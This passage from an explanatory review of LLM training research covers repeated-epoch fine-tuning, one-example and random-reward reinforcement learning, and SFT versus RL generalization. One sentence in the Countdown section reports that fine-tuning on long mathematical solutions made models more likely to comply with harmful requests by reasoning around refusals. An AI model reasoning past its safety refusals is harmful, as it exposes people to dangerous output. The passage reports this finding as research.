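| 32 | 1,600 | 100% | 39% | 36% | 23% |
| 128 | 400 | 100% | 38% | 30% | 12% |

Olmo3-7B stopped improving around when it had memorized the training solutions, meaning it predicted nearly every token in them correctly. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest using this memorization as a signal to stop adding epochs. Meanwhile, the loss on held-out solutions rose, which normally indicates overfitting. But that loss measures how well the model predicts another model's exact wording, and a model can solve a problem correctly in different words.

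Repetition also caused less forgetting. Olmo3-7B lost less accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after many epochs on 200 solutions than after the same number of updates on new solutions.

Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. The researchers had Qwen3-8B solve mathematics problems, then trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on either 400 correct solutions or 400 incorrect ones. The model trained on incorrect solutions scored higher on GPQA (29% against 23%) and on the 2024 competition (40% against 37%), and slightly lower on the 2025 competition (33% against 34%). This suggests that the model was not learning mathematics from the answers. But the incorrect solutions may still have contained many sound steps, and they probably came from harder problems.

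The quality of the solutions did matter in another comparison. Increasing the budget from 6,400 to 25,600 updates raised the best average accuracy from 26% to 36% when Qwen3-8B wrote the solutions, but left it at about 21% when a much smaller model wrote them. Repetition helped with both sets of solutions, while having more distinct solutions helped only when the stronger model had written them.

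### How much of the gain comes from finishing the answer

The tests cut off each response at 30,000 tokens, and a response with no final answer by then gets no credit. Models trained for one epoch finished 24% of their responses, compared with 89% after 32 epochs, so part of the improvement comes from learning to finish within the limit.

On GPQA, the higher completion rate could account for the whole improvement. The Olmo3-7B model trained for one epoch finished 244 of 792 attempts and got 43% of those right. After 16 epochs on fewer solutions, it finished 781 and got 41% right. If the single-epoch model had finished as often with the same accuracy, it would have scored 42% overall, slightly more than the 16-epoch model's 40%. Repetition may still have improved the reasoning, because a model probably finishes easy questions more often than hard ones, and the 16-epoch model was about as accurate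 on nearly the whole test. Comparing the models only on questions that both finished would separate better reasoning from more frequent completion.

It is unclear why the single-epoch model learned so little about stopping, even though both models had trained on 51,200 endings.

A poorly chosen learning rate, which sets the size of each update, probably doesn't explain the advantage of repetition. Kopiczko and colleagues chose the rate that worked best for a single epoch on 51,200 solutions and used it in all other conditions, which should have favored the single-epoch models. But they used one rate for the whole network, and separate rates for different layers might remove the advantage, as they did in Liu and colleagues' synthetic tasks.

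The accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, peaked at 8 epochs and then fell by more than half. Its learning rate was 50% higher than that of the other two models, and it memorized its training solutions sooner, so its decline may be due to the larger weight updates as well as its size.

### Replications and limits

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same advantage when fine-tuning a larger model, Qwen3-14B, on worked mathematics solutions. Every model in the table received 640 updates.

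| Distinct solutions | Epochs | Solutions per update | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48% | 47% | 45% |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66% | 63% | 55% |

The first two models had the same training budget, and the one trained on repeated solutions did much better. The third did better still, which Ren and colleagues attribute to its more varied data. But it also processed eight times as many solutions as the others, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

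Over eight epochs of fine-tuning, the models' accuracy on several tests first fell and then recovered to above its original level. Their answers became much longer as accuracy fell and shorter as it recovered. Early on, the models often repeated themselves without reaching a conclusion, as though they had learned to match the length of the solutions before learning to use it. A developer who stopped after one epoch could wrongly conclude that fine-tuning on mathematics does not help with other subjects.

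Ren and colleagues also trained models on solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The game teaches little mathematics beyond basic arithmetic, but its solutions involve trying an approach, checking it and going back. After this training, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 78% to 92% on a set of 500 competition problems and from 44% to 53% on GPQA. InternLM2.5-20B, which was larger but weaker at reasoning, improved by less than one point on the same competition problems. This is good evidence that the examples drew out knowledge the stronger model already had. But training on long mathematical solutions also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, apparently by reasoning their way around a refusal.

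Other developers have found that overfitting starts after fewer epochs. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning often begins to overfit between the second and fourth epochs, and suggests that small batches are partly responsible. Yet Kopiczko and colleagues used the smallest possible batches, and in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), models could repeat their fine-tuning data 64 times before overfitting. The learning rate may explain some of the disagreement. Ren and colleagues' model did not get worse over 16 epochs when the rate gradually fell to zero, but it got worse when they doubled the rate and kept it constant.

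Repeating the fine-tuning data can also make later training less effective. *Solvent* (2026) describes a model that plans how to make chemical compounds. It was fine-tuned on worked examples and then trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. The version fine-tuned for three epochs was ahead when reinforcement learning began, but the version fine-tuned for one epoch finished with a higher success rate, 53% against 47%. The extra epochs had made the model's attempts less varied, so there were fewer alternatives to reinforce.

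### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

In reinforcement learning for mathematics, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks their final answers. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely. In the widely used method GRPO, each solution's influence on the update depends on how its reward compares with those of the other solutions to the same problem:

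weight = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight solutions are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct solution has a weight of +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. If all eight are correct, their rewards don't differ, so the model learns nothing from them.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics, using one problem at a time. One problem is to find the speed of the wind on a sail, and its last step is to calculate the cube root of 2,048. The correct answer is about 12.7, although the answer key gives 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 58% of attempts.

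Training on the sail problem raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to a peak of 74.0%. Training on a single geometry problem worked about as well as training on a set of 1,209 problems that included it. Both raised MATH500 accuracy to 73.6%, and average accuracy across six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with the one problem and to 35.9% with the larger set. Most other problems tested also raised MATH500 accuracy by about 30 points or more.

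After 100 steps of training on the sail problem, the model solved it almost every time, but its average test score rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. This late improvement depended largely on an extra term in the loss that favors more varied output. Without that term, the model improved little after step 150. After about step 1,400, its solutions to the training problem became multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation, but its solutions to test problems remained readable and accurate.

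When a model trains repeatedly on a fixed solution, it can bring its loss close to zero by memorizing the text, because the next token at every position is always the same. In Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, only the problem and its answer stayed the same. The model wrote 1,024 new attempts at every step, or more than 1.4 million by step 1,400, so it probably trained on a great many distinct solutions to that one problem. Because reinforcement learning works only with solutions the model produces itself, it mainly strengthens methods the model already uses at least occasionally.

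Repeating tasks in reinforcement learning can hurt performance even though the model samples new attempts each time. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on 363 multi-step tasks. A second epoch brought no improvement and a third made performance worse, while the model's attempts became less varied.

Most of the gain from the sail problem occurred even without a correct answer. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward and kept only the term that favors varied output, the MATH500 score still rose to 63.4%. With 929,725 as the answer key, which the model practically never produced, the score rose to 64.4%. With the incorrect but more plausible answer 4, it reached only 57.0%, so rewarding a wrong answer did worse than giving no reward.

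Much of this improvement may come from presenting answers in the expected format. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that format explains much of the gain from training on some single problems, and on the full set of 1,209, but they found that the sail problem produced a clear gain beyond this. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several reports of large gains from reinforcement learning, including this one, understate how well the models did beforehand. For models with 7 billion parameters, *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) attributes 82% of the measured gain on subjects outside the training data to answer format, but this did not hold for the one larger model with a gain to analyze.

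Gains were also smaller in a different model family. Training on the sail problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 40.8% to 45.8% on MATH500. Training on all 1,209 problems raised it only to 43.2%, so this model gained little from either set.

### Rewards that contain no information

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a large set of problems but replaced the usual reward with less informative ones. The model initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, the same set of problems.

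| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: each solution had a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A random reward carries no information about which solutions are correct, so a model that improves with random rewards must have gained the ability in earlier training. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Shao and colleagues tried training a range of models on a single problem, which worked for Qwen models but seldom for others.

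They traced part of the effect to Qwen's habit of writing short programs as it reasons, even though it cannot run them. Before training, it did so in 65% of its solutions. Those solutions were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. With random rewards, the share of solutions containing code rose to over 90%. If the accuracy of each kind of solution had stayed the same, a share of 90% would have given an overall accuracy of

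0.9 × 60.9% + 0.1 × 28.0% = 57.6%

This is a gain of 8 points. Even if every solution had contained code, accuracy would have been 60.9%, so using code more often can explain at most about half of the 21-point gain.

In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues propose that random rewards favor a model's existing tendencies because of clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can benefit from changing a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, while a token with a probability of 0.9 could rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but this asymmetry leaves a small net push toward what the model already tends to do.

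Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each one, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a test that could not have been in the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that uninformative rewards lead Qwen to retrieve memorized answers instead of working them out, in which case training would not be drawing out a general ability. The starting score may also have been too low, since *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen did much worse when the questions came in the official chat format.

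Neither explanation covers the results in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Using newly generated arithmetic problems, they compared two copies of OLMo-2-7B saved during its original training, one at the end of general pretraining and the other after a further 5 billion tokens of carefully selected, task-focused text. Both copies trained on the same written solutions with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each.

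| Source of the solutions | Model trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Within each pair, the training data and rewards were identical, so the difference must come from what the model had learned before. A model's accuracy before this training was not always a good guide to what it had learned. Two other copies both scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems, but after training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

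In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a math problem, random rewards raised accuracy from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The instruction apparently led the model to produce mathematical reasoning, which the random updates could strengthen by chance.

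The best runs overstate the effect of random rewards, because identifying those runs requires knowing the correct answers. The average gains are a fairer measure, and they were much smaller. They still show that a model can improve at a task without any information about which answers are right, as long as earlier training has prepared it.

### Training on one rule and testing on another

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do, it might also preserve the model's ability to follow new instructions. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Under the rules given in the prompt, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12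 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model navigated city streets using compass directions during training and "left" and "right" in the test.

| Task with the changed rule | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown in pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
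| Navigation, shown in pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation scores are the share of individual steps the model got right. Reinforcement learning still needed a first stage of supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to answer in a consistent format. Reinforcement learning also let the model revise its answers after feedback from a checking program, so the two methods differed in more than the reward.

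Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure with the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They suspected that the models had learned to ignore the rules in the prompt because those rules never changed during training. To test this, they gave the models new instructions but scored the answers by the old ones. In Sokoban, for example, the prompt told the model to answer with numbers, but the scoring program accepted only "up", "down", "left" and "right". Most models scored about as well as they had on the training task, so they could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the new instructions.

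Lin and colleagues then varied the instructions. Each Sokoban example replaced the four commands with random words and explained what they meant, and the card examples gave the face cards different values. Models trained this way followed new instructions much better and did about as well as before on the original ones. As in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the model learned from contrasting examples which part of the input mattered. Adding worked reasoning to the answers prepared models for harder puzzles, such as larger grids or five cards, but varying the instructions did not. With both changes, supervised fine-tuning matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on these two tasks.

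Ren and colleagues also compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems, starting from Qwen3-14B and using the same number of updates. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions did better on all five reasoning tests, including those on programming and science. They do not conclude that it is better in general, because the total computation differed and reinforcement learning depends heavily on its settings. Chu and colleagues, by contrast, had trained their models on answers without long worked reasoning, which a model can memorize without learning a method for new cases.
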